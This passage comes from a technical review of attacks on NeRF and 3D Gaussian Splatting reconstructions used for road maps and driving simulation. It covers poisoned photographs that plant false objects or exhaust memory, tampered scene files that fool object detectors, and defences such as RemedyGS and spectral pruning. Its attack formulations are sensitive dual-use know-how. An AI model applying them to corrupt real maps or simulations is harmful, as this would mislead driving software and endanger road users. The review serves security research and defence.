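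The stereo and single-camera studies measured depth and, in some cases, the behaviour of the driving software. The three LiDAR studies by Nagata's group measured the vehicle's path. They did not measure errors in the resulting map or fit a NeRF or 3DGS scene to the corrupted data. Two earlier attacks did affect the map. One was the ORB-SLAM attack with false loop closures. In the other, Fukunaga and Sugawara (2024) injected random false measurements into LiDAR scans while a SLAM program was building its map. According to Nagata and colleagues, this corrupted the map, but the vehicle's later position error was mainly vertical, which is less dangerous than a sideways error.

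A 3DGS scene could respond differently from a LiDAR map. If the software initializes Gaussians at the LiDAR points, an injected wall produces false Gaussians. But the wall doesn't appear in the photographs, so the photometric loss would tend to make those Gaussians transparent or move them. A loss that also rewards agreement with the LiDAR distances would work against that correction.

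## Poisoned images that plant false content in one scene

An attacker who can alter the photographs may be able to avoid the correction that tends to remove a false LiDAR wall from a 3DGS scene. Three research groups have planted objects that appear from one chosen camera position, while the scene looks normal from elsewhere. All three attacks are digital, and nearly all the tests used small objects, rooms, gardens and single large objects. (Poisoned photographs can also target the victim's computer, as when Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Poison-splat*, used them to drive up the memory and time that fitting needs.)

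### The attacker's aim

Let v* be the target viewpoint, B the picture the attacker wants to appear there, and R(G, v) the rendering of a scene G from viewpoint v. Let G₀ be the scene that clean photographs would have produced. The attacker wants a scene G for which

E(G) = ‖R(G, v*) − B‖² + Σ ‖R(G, v) − R(G₀, v)‖²

is as small as possible, where the sum runs over all viewpoints v other than v*. The first term is small when the false content appears at the target. The second term is small when nothing changes anywhere else. Ke, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *StealthAttack*, state the aim in this form. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *IPA-NeRF*, minimise the first term alone and require the total error at the other viewpoints to stay below a small limit.

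An attacker who could write the scene file would only have to solve this one problem. A poisoner chooses a set of photographs D′ instead, and the victim's software then fits the scene by minimising its own loss L:

G(D′) = the scene G that minimises L(G, D′).

The poisoner therefore has to find a D′ that makes E(G(D′)) small, usually provided that no pixel changes by more than ε. This is a bi-level problem, because one minimisation is nested inside another. To know whether a small change to one photograph helps, the attacker has to know how the whole fit would turn out with that change. Because a fit takes tens of thousands of steps, attackers only approximate the solution, typically by alternating between improving the photographs and continuing the fit.

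Wu, Feng and Huang had already treated the poisoning of a NeRF as a two-level problem in *Shielding the Unseen* (2023). They tried to protect privacy by slightly shifting the pixels of photographs to prevent anyone from reconstructing the scene. An attacker who plants chosen content must also keep the rest of the scene intact.

### Why one altered photograph fails

The obvious attack, painting an object into only the photograph taken from the target viewpoint, can have little or no effect if each spot on a surface must have one brightness from all sides. Suppose a spot on a wall has a true brightness of 0.9 and appears in twenty photographs, and the attacker paints it 0.1 in one of them. The squared error is smallest at the mean of the twenty values, which is 0.86. The absolute error, which makes up most of the 3DGS loss, is smallest at the median, which is still 0.9, so under absolute error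 the altered photograph has no effect.

An altered photograph is a little easier to fit in real scenes, because colour can depend on viewing direction. In 3DGS, however, colour varies smoothly with direction, so a large change in the target view also changes neighbouring views, where other photographs contradict it. The scene could also match the altered photograph with a small floating object in front of the target camera, where no other camera sees it. But densification adds Gaussians next to existing ones, so training is presumably unlikely to place any in an empty spot by itself.

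Ke and colleagues tried the simple attack on seven scenes from Mip-NeRF 360, a collection of indoor and outdoor scenes recorded from all around. They scored the false object by comparing its pixels in the rendering with those in the intended picture. The PSNR was 13.22 decibels, almost the same as the 13.21 they report without an attack. A PSNR of 13 decibels corresponds to a typical colour error of about 22 per cent of the full range, so the object was effectively absent. They count an attack as successful if the object scores above 25 decibels (a typical error below 6 per cent) and the PSNR of views kept out of the fit falls by no more than 3 decibels. The simple attack succeeded in none of the seven scenes.

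### Small changes to every photograph

Jiang and colleagues spread the change over the whole training set. Their program copies the partly trained NeRF and trains the copy for a few steps towards the false image at the target viewpoint. It then renders the copy from the viewpoints of the training photographs, limits how far each pixel can differ from its value in the original photograph, and replaces the photographs with these renderings. The original NeRF continues training on them, and the program repeats the cycle until training is complete.

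The altered photographs show roughly what the scene would look like if the reconstruction had already moved slightly towards the attacker's goal, so fitting the photographs pushes it further in that direction. The normal fitting steps also leave out the photograph from the target viewpoint, which would directly contradict the illusion. By default, a pixel can change by up to 32 brightness levels, presumably out of 256. An optional term penalises differences from a clean NeRF's renderings at eight viewpoints around the target.

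The main tests used eight synthetic objects, each with 100 training images, and two target pictures that look nothing like the objects. The target view scored 25.1 decibels on average when the attackers planted a picture of the Earth, and 19.3 when they planted one named "Starry". Views held out of training scored 26.9 and 26.1 decibels, compared with 29.8 for a clean NeRF, so the attack also visibly damaged other views. Jiang and colleagues don't set a threshold for success or report a success rate.

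They also varied the settings on one of the objects, a Lego model. Adding the penalty at neighbouring viewpoints raised quality at the unseen views from 26.3 to 28.1 decibels and lowered it only slightly at the target, from 25.9 to 25.2. Halving the default limit on pixel changes left quality at the target about the same (25.3) and improved the unseen views (29.7). Both got clearly worse only at a quarter of the limit.

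In the main tests, this attack needed access to the network while it was being fitted. Jiang and colleagues describe the attack as small perturbations to the training set alone, but their program rewrote that set 1,000 times during the fit, each time using the network's current state. The reported scores are for the network this process produced. Someone who uploads photographs once can't adapt them this way, and would need a fixed set of altered photographs to work on a network that the victim fits from scratch. The paper reports no test of this.

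The attack also did worse when Ke and colleagues ran it on the Mip-NeRF 360 dataset with two faster NeRF variants, Nerfacto and Instant-NGP. The false object scored 16.0 and 17.6 decibels, while the unseen views dropped to 21.9 and 20.0. They used half as many training steps as Jiang and colleagues used for these variants, which may have weakened the attack. When they adapted the method to 3DGS, the false object scored 13.2 decibels, no better than without an attack.

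### Seed points in empty space

Ke and colleagues' method relies on places that the other cameras can't see, either because they are outside those cameras' fields of view or because a real object blocks the view. A false object can survive there because the other photographs don't show that the space is empty.

To find these places, the attacker first fits a clean scene and estimates how much material surrounds each point in space. For each pixel of the false object, the attacker follows the ray from the target camera to the real surface, picks the emptiest point along it, and puts a Gaussian of the right colour there. The victim's fit then starts from a point cloud that includes these seeds. The attacker also paints the object into the target photograph so that the fit tends to keep them. Emptiness is only a rough guide to whether other cameras can see a place, because every camera in a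 room may look through the empty air above a table.

The method also adds random noise to every photograph except the target one. The noise is strong at the start of the fit and fades to nothing by the end. Because it differs from image to image, the photographs are less consistent with each other early on and suppress the false object less. The later steps, which have less noise, restore the rest of the scene.

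The following results are averages over the seven Mip-NeRF 360 scenes.

| What the attacker alters | False object (dB) | Unseen views (dB) | Successful scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target photograph | 13.2 | 29.5 | 0 of 7 |
| Target photograph and noise | 13.3 | 27.8 | 0 of 7 |
| Target photograph and seed points | 26.0 | 29.4 | 6 of 7 |
| All three | 27.0 | 27.8 | 7 of 7 |

The seed points account for nearly all of the attack's success. Adding the noise makes the attack work in the last remaining scene, but lowers image quality in the unseen views by 1.6 decibels. To plant seeds, the attacker needs write access to the point cloud from which the fit starts. The noise changes with every step, so adding it requires control of the fitting software. For this reason, Ke and colleagues call this part a backdoor attack with a small change to training. An attacker who controls only the photographs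 gets the result in the top row. Altered images might in principle make structure-from-motion produce false seeds, but the researchers inserted theirs directly.

The method did less well on Tanks & Temples, another collection of real indoor and outdoor scenes. The false object scored 21.3 decibels there, and the score for unseen views fell from 30.6 to 27.6, so the averages missed both success thresholds. Across 36 cases from three collections, the method succeeded in 64 to 83 per cent, depending on the thresholds.

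The attack's success depended strongly on how much the photographs overlapped. In Free, a collection with irregular camera paths, the false object scored 29.9 decibels at target viewpoints with low coverage, 26.7 with medium coverage and 17.5 with high coverage. *IPA-NeRF* with Instant-NGP did slightly better in the high-coverage case, at 18.0. Ke and colleagues acknowledge that their method struggles when views overlap heavily. It still worked well with several targets, and the false objects scored 27 decibels on average with four target viewpoints 90 degrees apart.

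Poisoned scenes contained 88 per cent fewer Gaussians than clean ones, which the researchers attribute to the noise. A victim who knows the usual size of such a scene might therefore detect the attack.

### When the attacker does the fitting

*GaussTrap* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) assumes much more access. The attacker fits the scene, then offers the finished model for download or distributes it through a malicious service. The attack falls between poisoning and tampering, because false training images create the content but the victim receives only the finished model.

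The attack exploits densification and cycles through three stages of training. The attack stage fits the scene only to the false picture at the target viewpoint. The large errors produce large gradients for the Gaussians there, so the densification rules clone and split them. According to Hong and colleagues, this creates a dense cluster of tiny Gaussians that reproduces the picture from that one angle and is barely visible from others. The stabilisation stage fits the scene to a clean model's renderings from slightly different angles around the target, which removes artefacts such as dark floating clouds from nearby views. The clean training stage then uses the original photographs to repair the rest of the scene.

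On Mip-NeRF 360, the false content included speed limit signs, pedestrians and vehicles. The target view scored 37.7 decibels and the unseen views 26.0, compared with 30.6 and 25.7 for *StealthAttack* in the same tests. On synthetic objects, the target view scored 36.2 or 40.9 decibels, depending on the planted picture, and the unseen views about 28. On Tanks & Temples, the target view scored 39.8 decibels and the unseen views 22.9.

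These target scores aren't comparable with those of Ke and colleagues, who measured only the pixels of the false object. Hong and colleagues mention no such restriction, so their scores presumably cover the whole image, much of which is unaltered background in a real scene. Their comparison tables also omit a clean 3DGS scene, so it's hard to tell how much the attack damaged the other views.

*GaussTrap* measures its attack by image quality and doesn't report a success rate or define a threshold for one. The published paper therefore doesn't support a claim that the attack succeeds in more than 92 per cent of cases.

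Leaving out the clean training stage ruined the scene, with every kind of view, including the target, falling to about 10 decibels. Leaving out stabilisation lowered the unseen views only from 28.0 to 26.1. More time on the attack stage improved the target but worsened the other views, while more time on stabilisation worsened the target but improved its neighbours. Letting densification run longer also made the false picture clearer, which fits the researchers' explanation of the mechanism. The attack can weaken if objects block much of the target view or if that view lies far from the recorded camera path.

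Checking for unusually large files would not have caught the attack in the researchers' example, where the poisoned scene had about 727,000 Gaussians and the clean one 973,000. The attack adds Gaussians near the target, but the normal deletion of faint ones removes more elsewhere.

Simple repairs did not remove the false content. After the researchers deleted the 40 per cent of Gaussians that seemed least important, the target view still scored about 30.5 decibels. A further 1,000 steps of fitting on clean photographs left the false picture in place and lowered the score on unseen views from 28.0 to 25.5. Hong and colleagues attribute this drop to a disturbed balance between the three stages. It is still odd that clean photographs made the scene worse, and the result may depend on how the researchers set up the extra fitting. When they used an editing tool to remove an object from a poisoned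 scene, severe artefacts also appeared in views that had looked normal.

### How far the illusion reaches along a road

All three groups measured the attack's effect as the camera turned away from the target viewpoint. In an indoor scene, *StealthAttack* mainly affected views within five degrees. The effect of *GaussTrap* faded gradually. One degree from the target, its renderings scored 17.8 decibels against clean ones from the same position, rising to 22.4 at four degrees. At five degrees, where the stabilisation stage had trained the scene to look clean, the score was 27.9. *IPA-NeRF* disturbed a wider range of views. With the picture of the Earth, views 13 and 15 degrees away averaged 22.4 decibels, although the attack included a penalty for changes at exactly those angles.

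The distance a car travels before its viewing angle changes by five degrees depends on where the object is. Suppose a side-facing camera passes a false object on a wall 10 metres away. The angle changes by five degrees after 0.87 metres, which takes about 0.06 seconds at 50 km/h. A camera taking ten images a second moves 1.4 metres between images at this speed, so the object would show clearly in perhaps one image.

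A sign ahead stays at nearly the same angle for much longer. A sign 40 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side of the camera's path appears 4.3 degrees from the direction of travel. The angle increases by five degrees, to 9.3, when the sign is 18 metres ahead, by which time the car has driven about 22 metres in 1.6 seconds. A camera in the next lane, 3.5 metres to the side, would already be at the five-degree limit 40 metres from the sign.

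This calculation assumes that the false content sits on the sign. *StealthAttack* puts its Gaussians at the emptiest point on each ray, which may be close to the target camera. If they float 5 metres in front of the camera, a camera moving forward passes them in 0.36 seconds. Before that, they drift away from the sign in the image. The published tests varied the viewing angle but did not test a camera approaching the sign, so they don't show how long the object would stay visible from the driver's viewpoint.

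The illusion also doesn't appear in the camera images of a car on the real street. It affects only software that uses the reconstruction, such as a simulator, a map-extraction program or a localisation system. A simulator that replays a recorded drive may render the exact target viewpoint, because the attacker can choose one of the recorded camera positions as the target. If the simulated car takes a different path, the illusion may not appear in its rendered images.

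### From test scenes to road maps

There is little evidence from road scenes. Jiang and colleagues used two scenes recorded on real roads. In one, they used Instant-NGP and changed a "no passing" sign to "no parking" as seen from one viewpoint. They published a picture of the result but no scores for it, and in the paper's introduction they describe the sign as a stop sign. Ke and colleagues show a result for the "road" scene in the Free collection, also without a separate score. Hong and colleagues planted traffic signs and vehicles, but in general-purpose scenes. None of the three groups reports a test on a driving dataset with several cameras and LiDAR, or measures how the false content affects driving software.

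A drive produces many images that conflict with a planted illusion. At ten images a second, a fifteen-second recording contains 150 images per camera, or 900 from six cameras. Successive images from the front camera overlap heavily, and *StealthAttack* did worst under heavy overlap. But all the cameras move along the same line, so many places beside the road and behind parked cars may appear in only a few images. These places would suit hidden seed points. Only a test on recorded drives could show which effect is stronger.

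It's also unclear how an attacker would get the necessary access to a map maker's data. A company that collects images from many cars might accept altered photographs from one of them, but *StealthAttack* needed more than photographs, and *IPA-NeRF* needs access to the fit while it runs. A company that computes camera poses and sparse points itself has no reason to accept a contributor's point cloud. LiDAR points may be an exception, because they come from the contributing vehicle. If the fit starts from them, a contributor who can edit the LiDAR recording could plant seeds, although none of the three groups tried this.

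An attacker who controls a whole recording could take a simpler approach and insert the same 3D object into every image, with the correct size and position in each, and add matching LiDAR points. Multi-view consistency would then help the attacker, because all the data from that drive would be consistent with the false object. Recordings from other cars could still contradict it. The methods in this section solve the harder problem of showing an object from one viewpoint and hiding it from the rest, which is useful mainly if the attacker expects someone to inspect the scene from other positions.

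For a map, it matters whether the false content changes the shape of the scene or only its appearance. In the road example from Jiang and colleagues, putting a different symbol on an existing sign needs only a change of colour. This could put a wrong entry in a map if software reads the sign from the affected view, but the road's shape could stay correct. *StealthAttack* and *GaussTrap* add Gaussians at definite positions, so they change the geometry. However, all three groups scored colour images, and none measured errors in depth, surfaces or road edges.

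*StealthAttack* chooses a depth for each pixel separately, so the added geometry may not have the shape of the object it depicts. A car that looks solid from the target viewpoint may consist of Gaussians scattered at different distances. A depth image rendered from that viewpoint would probably show a false surface, perhaps a ragged one. Software that uses the centres of the Gaussians as a point cloud would include the false points even if they are invisible in every ordinary rendering.

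## Poisoned images that exhaust memory and computing time

An attacker can also alter photographs so that a 3DGS scene takes more memory and time to compute, without planting any object in it. Lu and colleagues call their digital attack of this kind Poison-splat. They tested it on synthetic objects, rooms, gardens and landmarks, but not on recordings from cars. The studies of defences use the same scenes.

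### From fine texture to a full graphics card

A plain wall needs few Gaussians, because one large Gaussian of the right colour can cover much of it. Suppose a patch of wall takes up 100 × 100 pixels in a photograph, and the attacker covers it with 625 faint light and dark squares, each four pixels wide. A large Gaussian can reproduce only their average colour, so an error remains almost everywhere. This error produces a gradient on the Gaussian during fitting, and if the gradient is large enough, the densification rule splits the Gaussian. The smaller Gaussians still cover several squares each, so they may split again. If each square ended up with its own Gaussian, the patch would need 625 Gaussians.

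Each extra Gaussian takes up memory, adds work to every fitting step and slows rendering. Lu and colleagues found that memory use and fitting time both rise with the number of Gaussians.

The attacker wants a set of photographs D′ for which the fitted scene G(D′) costs as much as possible. This is another bi-level problem, and the attacker can't solve it directly by gradient descent, because the fit adds and deletes Gaussians in whole numbers. Lu and colleagues therefore maximise a substitute, the total variation of each image V:

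TV(V) = Σ √((V[i+1, j] − V[i, j])² + (V[i, j+1] − V[i, j])²),

where V[i, j] is the value of the pixel in row i and column j. An image of one uniform colour scores zero, and fine, high-contrast texture scores high.

Sharpening each photograph separately worked much less well because the added textures were inconsistent from view to view, so the fit couldn't turn them into 3D detail. In the full attack, the attacker first fits their own copy of the scene. They render the copy from one camera position, sharpen the rendering within a fixed limit, train the copy briefly on the result, and move on to another position. Because the texture then comes from a single 3D scene, it stays largely consistent between views, which helps the attack.

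### Results with a limit on pixel changes

In the main tests, no pixel value could change by more than 16 levels out of 255. The table lists five of the 38 scenes, with the value for clean photographs first and for poisoned ones second.

| Scene | Gaussians (millions) | Peak memory (GB) | Fitting time (minutes) | Rendering speed (images per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot dogs (synthetic) | 0.185 → 1.147 | 3.3 → 29.7 | 8.6 → 17.4 | 443 → 69 |
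| Room | 1.513 → 7.129 | 12.3 → 46.2 | 25.4 → 48.0 | 154 → 35 |
| Bicycle (outdoors) | 5.793 → 10.129 | 17.7 → 27.1 | 33.4 → 44.4 | 69 → 43 |
| Courthouse | 0.604 → 0.733 | 11.4 → 12.7 | 13.8 → 14.5 | 284 → 220 |
| Palace | 0.711 → 0.696 | 9.0 → 8.4 | 14.3 → 14.5 | 185 → 186 |

Five of the 38 scenes needed more than 24 GB, the memory of many common graphics cards, so a service running on such cards would have failed on them. None of the five came from Tanks & Temples, which includes the courthouse and the palace.

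Storing the Gaussians accounts for little of this memory. Each Gaussian has 59 four-byte numbers, and a typical optimiser keeps three further copies of them, so 1.147 million Gaussians take up about 1.1 GB. Most of the remaining increase in the hot dog scene presumably comes from working memory for rendering, which grows when many Gaussians overlap in the same part of the image. Lu and colleagues suggest that this overlap might be a better target for the attack than the total number of Gaussians.

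The increase in the number of Gaussians ranged from a factor of 6.2 for the hot dogs to 1.21 for the courthouse, and the number for the palace fell slightly. Differences in texture explain part of this range. Lu and colleagues found that images with more texture need more Gaussians even without an attack, so the attack can add more where surfaces are smooth. Their results for Mip-NeRF 360 fit this explanation. The number of Gaussians grew by a factor of 3.5 to 4.8 in the four indoor scenes, which have walls and worktops, and by a factor of 1.4 to 2.1 in the five outdoor scenes, which are full of grass and leaves.

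The courthouse doesn't fit so well, because it had few Gaussians to begin with and still gained few. Lu and colleagues don't explain this case. Faint texture on a large building might not line up well enough between distant camera positions, but they didn't test this.

The attack also changes how the reconstructed scene looks. In the bicycle scene, the trees seemed to have denser leaves, and in two indoor scenes some reflections disappeared.

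### Results without a limit

When Lu and colleagues removed the limit on pixel changes, even the courthouse scene grew 5.6-fold, to 3.388 million Gaussians and 29.9 GB of memory. The hot dog scene reached 4.272 million Gaussians, 23 times as many as with clean images. Memory use for a synthetic ship scene rose from 3.7 to 81.0 GB, and its fitting time rose from 9 to 44 minutes. Of the 38 scenes, 23 exceeded 24 GB.

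These images no longer resemble the originals, so anyone who looks at them would notice the change. Their PSNR against the clean photographs is about 4 to 8 decibels, compared with about 26 to 28 for images made under the limit.

### Other software and partial control

The attacker doesn't need to know which version of 3DGS the victim uses. Lu and colleagues gave the same poisoned images to Scaffold-GS, a variant that organises its Gaussians around anchor points. With the pixel limit in place, the number of Gaussians rose by 1.5 to 5 times, but peak memory rose by at most 1.6 times. Mip-Splatting, another variant, did much worse, nearly filling an 80 GB card in most of the real scenes, though one step in its densification code needs a lot of memory even for clean images.

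The attacker needs to control most of the photographs of a scene. When Lu and colleagues poisoned a random 20 per cent of the images, the room scene stayed at about 1.5 million Gaussians. It reached 1.9 million with 40 per cent of the images poisoned, and 3.6 million with 60 per cent.

### Capping the Gaussians and smoothing the images

The simplest defence is to cap the number of Gaussians. Lu and colleagues tried a cap of 2 million on the room scene, well above the 1.5 million that clean photographs required. Peak memory fell from 46.2 to 14.2 GB, but the PSNR fell from 29.1 to 19.0 decibels, which they consider nearly unusable. The fitting program doesn't distinguish false texture from real detail, so it uses many of the allowed Gaussians on false texture. A cap of 6 million brought the PSNR back to 28.0 decibels, but peak memory rose to 36.2 GB. The same cap gave only 20.3 decibels on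 the bicycle scene, so no single cap suits every scene.

Smoothing the photographs before fitting removes much of the added texture, along with real detail. In *RemedyGS*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared both simple defences with their own, which repairs only the images it identifies as poisoned. The table gives averages over the nine Mip-NeRF 360 scenes under the attack with limited pixel changes.

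| Photographs and defence | Gaussians (millions) | Peak memory (GB) | Image quality (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no defence | 3.18 | 12.1 | 27.5 |
| Poisoned, no defence | 7.04 | 24.0 | 24.7 |
| Poisoned, cap | 3.77 | 13.2 | 22.6 |
| Poisoned, smoothing | 1.70 | 9.1 | 26.4 |
| Poisoned, RemedyGS | 2.50 | 10.6 | 27.3 |

The cap gave worse images than no defence. Smoothing did better, but a service that can't recognise poisoned images has to smooth everyone's photographs. Smoothing clean photographs lowered the scores of two real indoor scenes by only 0.3 and 0.5 decibels, but it lowered those of two synthetic objects by 8.7 and 12.6 decibels. Oddly, one of those objects, a chair, scored lower with smoothed clean photographs than with smoothed poisoned ones, so the synthetic results deserve some caution.

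### Finding and repairing poisoned images

RemedyGS uses two neural networks to avoid smoothing everything. A small detector classifies each image as clean or poisoned by checking for unnatural local texture. If an image is classified as poisoned, a second network, the purifier, estimates the original. Li and colleagues trained both networks on pairs of clean and poisoned images from 320 scenes. They then reduced blur in the restored images by further training the purifier against a third network, which learns to distinguish restored images from clean ones.

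The detector correctly classified 99.4 per cent of images from Mip-NeRF 360, 97.4 per cent from the synthetic objects and 94.0 per cent from Tanks & Temples. Missing a few poisoned images does little harm. When Li and colleagues left 10 per cent of a scene's poisoned images unrepaired, memory use and computing time hardly rose, which agrees with Lu and colleagues' result for 20 per cent. False alarms can reduce quality a little, by about one decibel for a clean synthetic plant.

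Li and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the defence. This attacker still maximises total variation, but also favours poisoned images that are statistically close to the clean ones. On the chair, the attack raised the number of Gaussians from 0.50 million to between 0.90 and 0.93 million, and RemedyGS brought it back to about 0.49 million. Image quality recovered to between 32.6 and 33.3 decibels, compared with 35.8 for clean photographs.

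This is weak evidence of robustness. The only other object in the test was the plant, whose Gaussian count hardly grows under attack. More importantly, the attacker didn't use the detector's or purifier's parameters to search for images that get past them. An attacker with a copy of both networks could do so, and the published test doesn't show how well RemedyGS would withstand such an attack.

### Deleting suspicious Gaussians

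Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Defense Against Resource-Targeting Attack in 3D Gaussian Splatting*, leave the photographs alone and change the fitting. Their method treats detail as a mixture of spatial frequencies, where a high frequency means that brightness changes over a short distance. A narrow Gaussian contains more high frequencies than a wide one. For a Gaussian whose width along its narrowest axis is s, the program computes

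S = exp(−2π²t²s²),

where t is a fixed reference frequency. S is close to 1 for a very thin Gaussian and close to 0 for a wide one. The program multiplies (1 − S)² by a count of how often the Gaussian appears in a sample of the views. Every 100 steps, it deletes the 3 to 5 per cent of Gaussians with the lowest scores, which are thin and rarely seen.

Chen and colleagues also change the loss. They observed that fine detail in clean images runs in many directions, while the attack's texture runs mostly in a few. Their loss therefore penalises renderings with strongly directional detail, and another term favours smooth renderings.

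On Mip-NeRF 360, the defence reduced the average number of Gaussians in attacked scenes from 7.05 to 1.88 million, below the 3.19 million in clean scenes. Peak memory fell from 24.4 to 11.5 GB, slightly below the clean level. Fitting time fell from 41 to 31 minutes but remained above the 25 minutes needed for clean photographs. Memory use for the hot dog scene fell from 28.1 to 7.8 GB, still more than three times its clean value.

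Image quality recovered only partly. The indoor bonsai scene scored 27.1 decibels without a defence, 22.7 with a cap of 0.8 million Gaussians, and 29.1 with the spectral defence. Li and colleagues report 27.0 decibels for the same scene without a defence and 31.3 with RemedyGS. The two undefended scores are close, so a rough comparison seems fair, and it favours RemedyGS on this scene.

The spectral defence deletes a fixed share of Gaussians even when the photographs are clean. It cut the clean bicycle scene from 5.8 to 1.3 million Gaussians. Against the attack without a pixel limit, it reduced the chair scene's memory use from 47.4 to 28.5 GB, which would still overload a 24 GB card. Chen and colleagues report no test against an attacker who knows the defence and could perhaps avoid its penalty by spreading the added texture evenly over all directions.

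### What follows for a map provider

A map provider is most exposed if it fits a separate scene to each upload, because one contributor then controls all the photographs of that scene. If it pools recordings from many cars, a single contributor may supply too few images to increase memory use or computing time much. But Lu and colleagues' test may overstate this protection because its images were chosen at random. One car's images cover a continuous stretch of road, and they could be the majority of the images of a quiet street.

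The likely extra computing load depends on how closely streets resemble the test scenes. Tanks & Temples is probably the nearest match because it includes buildings and vehicles. Chen and colleagues found that average fitting time there rose from 14.0 to 18.7 minutes, or 33 per cent. If one upload in ten were poisoned, the provider's total fitting time would rise by about 3 per cent. That would be a minor problem compared with a job that ran out of memory and crashed others. Streets also have smooth asphalt and concrete, which might make their reconstructions grow more like those of the indoor scenes, but only a test on driving data could settle this.

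A crude cap on the number of Gaussians could limit memory and computing time but introduce errors into the map. Li and colleagues observed that, under a cap, sharpened regions draw Gaussians away from the rest of the scene and leave some places with none. A capped reconstruction of a street could therefore lose detail in its signs or kerbs, although none of the three studies measured this. If the attack raised demand to 7.1 million Gaussians, as in the room scene, a cap of 2 million that reduced every region by the same share would leave a sign that needs 500 Gaussians with about 140, perhaps enough for its outline but not its lettering. A kerb may be at greater risk because it often differs little in colour from the road, so it may get few new Gaussians before the cap takes effect.

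The attacker could try to cause this by adding texture to trees and walls while leaving the sign untouched. The other defences might also damage road features. Smoothing blurs small lettering, and the spectral defence could flag poles, railings and lane markings because their fine detail runs in only a few directions. These effects are also inferences.

A provider can limit the damage by running each upload as a separate job with its own memory limit. If a job reaches the limit, the provider can stop it and have someone inspect the photographs, instead of publishing whatever scene fits within the limit. Unpoisoned recordings of complicated streets would sometimes reach the limit too, so this adds work and delays some updates.

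## Tampering with finished scenes used to test driving software

Edits to a finished scene file take effect directly, with no later fitting step to undo them. Hull, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *ComplicitSplat* that many finished 3DGS scenes are available for download, often without the original photographs, so users have nothing to compare them with.

For driving, the main concern is simulation, where a tampered scene could produce a false test result without any change to a real road. The attacks in this section are all digital. Researchers tested them on scenes of cars, signs, household objects and similar subjects, not on recorded drives.

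### Colour that depends on the viewing direction

3DGS describes the colour of each Gaussian with spherical harmonics, a fixed set of smooth patterns over all viewing directions. The usual 48 colour numbers are 16 coefficients each for red, green and blue. The first coefficient sets a constant value, and the others raise or lower it depending on the direction. With the constant and one further term, the brightness of a Gaussian might be

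b(θ) = 0.5 + 0.4 cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the camera's direction and the front of the object. The brightness is 0.9 from the front (θ = 0), 0.5 from the side and 0.1 from behind. An attacker can use this freedom, meant for reflections, to give one object two appearances.

However, the colour can't change abruptly with viewing angle. In the example, moving five degrees away from the front lowers the brightness by only 0.002. Using all 16 coefficients allows faster changes, but if the brightness stays between 0 and 1 in every direction, five degrees can change it by at most about 0.13. View-dependent colour therefore suits an attacker who wants a car to look different from above and from the street, which are up to 90 degrees apart, much better than one who wants to hide a false sign from a camera in the next lane. The gradual change also means that a false colour aimed at approaching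 traffic would stay nearly constant during the whole approach, whereas the illusions planted through training images may last for only a few frames.

### CLOAK and DAGGER

*3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities*, a shorter paper by the same group (Hull, Yang and colleagues, 2025), describes two attacks. In one, CLOAK, the attacker controls the training images but doesn't edit the stored scene. The researchers rendered a synthetic car from 210 positions. It looked normal from 110 of them, had a road texture from 80 overhead positions, and showed a stop sign from 20 positions directly behind it. A 3DGS scene fitted to these images reproduced all three appearances.

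They then ran YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, on renderings of the scene. It found the car in 80 of the 110 normal views and missed it in 78 of the 80 overhead views. Some of those 78 misses would probably have occurred without the attack. The paper gives no detection rate for an untampered car seen from the same overhead positions, but in the group's later tests on three ordinary cars seen from above, YOLOv8 found them in only 30 to 47 per cent of views.

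DAGGER edits the Gaussians directly and needs the scene file and full access to the detector. Let Θ be the numbers the attacker may change, Θ₀ their original values, R(Θ) the rendered image, M the detector and y the correct answer. The attacker looks for

the Θ that maximises ℓ(M(R(Θ)), y), provided that ‖Θ − Θ₀‖ ≤ ε,

where ℓ measures the detector's error and ε limits the change. The program renders the object, runs the detector, works out how each number affects the error, and moves all of them slightly in the harmful direction. If the total change exceeds ε, it scales the change back, and then it repeats the cycle. To make the detector report a particular false object, the attacker instead reduces its error with respect to the false label.

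The program gets these effects from the same weighted sum of colours that fitting uses. If wᵢₚ is the weight of Gaussian i in pixel p, then

∂ℓ/∂cᵢ = Σₚ wᵢₚ ∂ℓ/∂Cₚ,

where cᵢ is the Gaussian's colour, Cₚ is the pixel's colour and the sum runs over the pixels. The program therefore makes the largest changes to Gaussians that are clearly visible in pixels to which the detector is sensitive.

Hull and colleagues tested DAGGER on Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions of an image and then classifies them. After small changes to the scene's colours, the detector classified a car as a person with more than 70 per cent confidence. In other examples, it classified the car as an elephant or a stop sign, and a stop sign as a television, a train or a bird. These are individual examples chosen for specific viewpoints. The paper gives no success rate and doesn't test whether the altered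 scene also fools a detector the attacker has not seen.

### Camouflage without access to the detector

ComplicitSplat requires the least access of the three attacks. The attacker has a scene file but neither the original photographs nor the detector, and changes the object's appearance so thoroughly that most detectors should be fooled. The program renders the scene from chosen positions and uses a generative image editor to replace, for example, the surface of a car with grass. It then continues fitting the scene to minimise

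α Σ L(R(G, v), edited image) + β Σ L(R(G, v), original rendering),

where L is the usual 3DGS loss. The first sum runs over viewpoints v in the target region and the second over viewpoints outside it. The attacker sets α and β to balance the two aims. From time to time, the program renders the changed scene again and makes new edited images from it.

The second sum keeps the camouflage within the target region. In one scene, the attack gave a horse zebra stripes. Just outside the target region, the structural similarity between the clean and altered renderings (1 means identical) was 0.85 with the second sum and 0.45 without it.

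Hull and colleagues measured the effect on six detectors: Faster R-CNN, the transformer-based DETR, and four versions of YOLO. They counted an attack as successful if a detector recognised the object in a clean view but not in the altered one. The table gives results over all six detectors.

| Object | Altered to look like | Detected in clean scene (%) | Detected in altered scene (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
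|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car from above | Grass | 52.8 | 24.8 | 65.4 |
| Car from above | Road | 52.8 | 28.7 | 50.7 |
| Stop sign | Clock | 82.5 | 26.3 | 58.6 |
| Stop sign | Football | 82.5 | 28.8 | 40.3 |

The figures for the stop sign are not quite consistent. If the football attack succeeded in 40 per cent of the views where detectors had found the clean sign, the detectors should still have found it in about 49 per cent of all views, not 29. The figures for the clock have a smaller discrepancy of the same kind. The detection rates come from the paper's tests of defences and the success rates from its main results, so they may describe separate runs, but both sets of figures show a large loss of detections.

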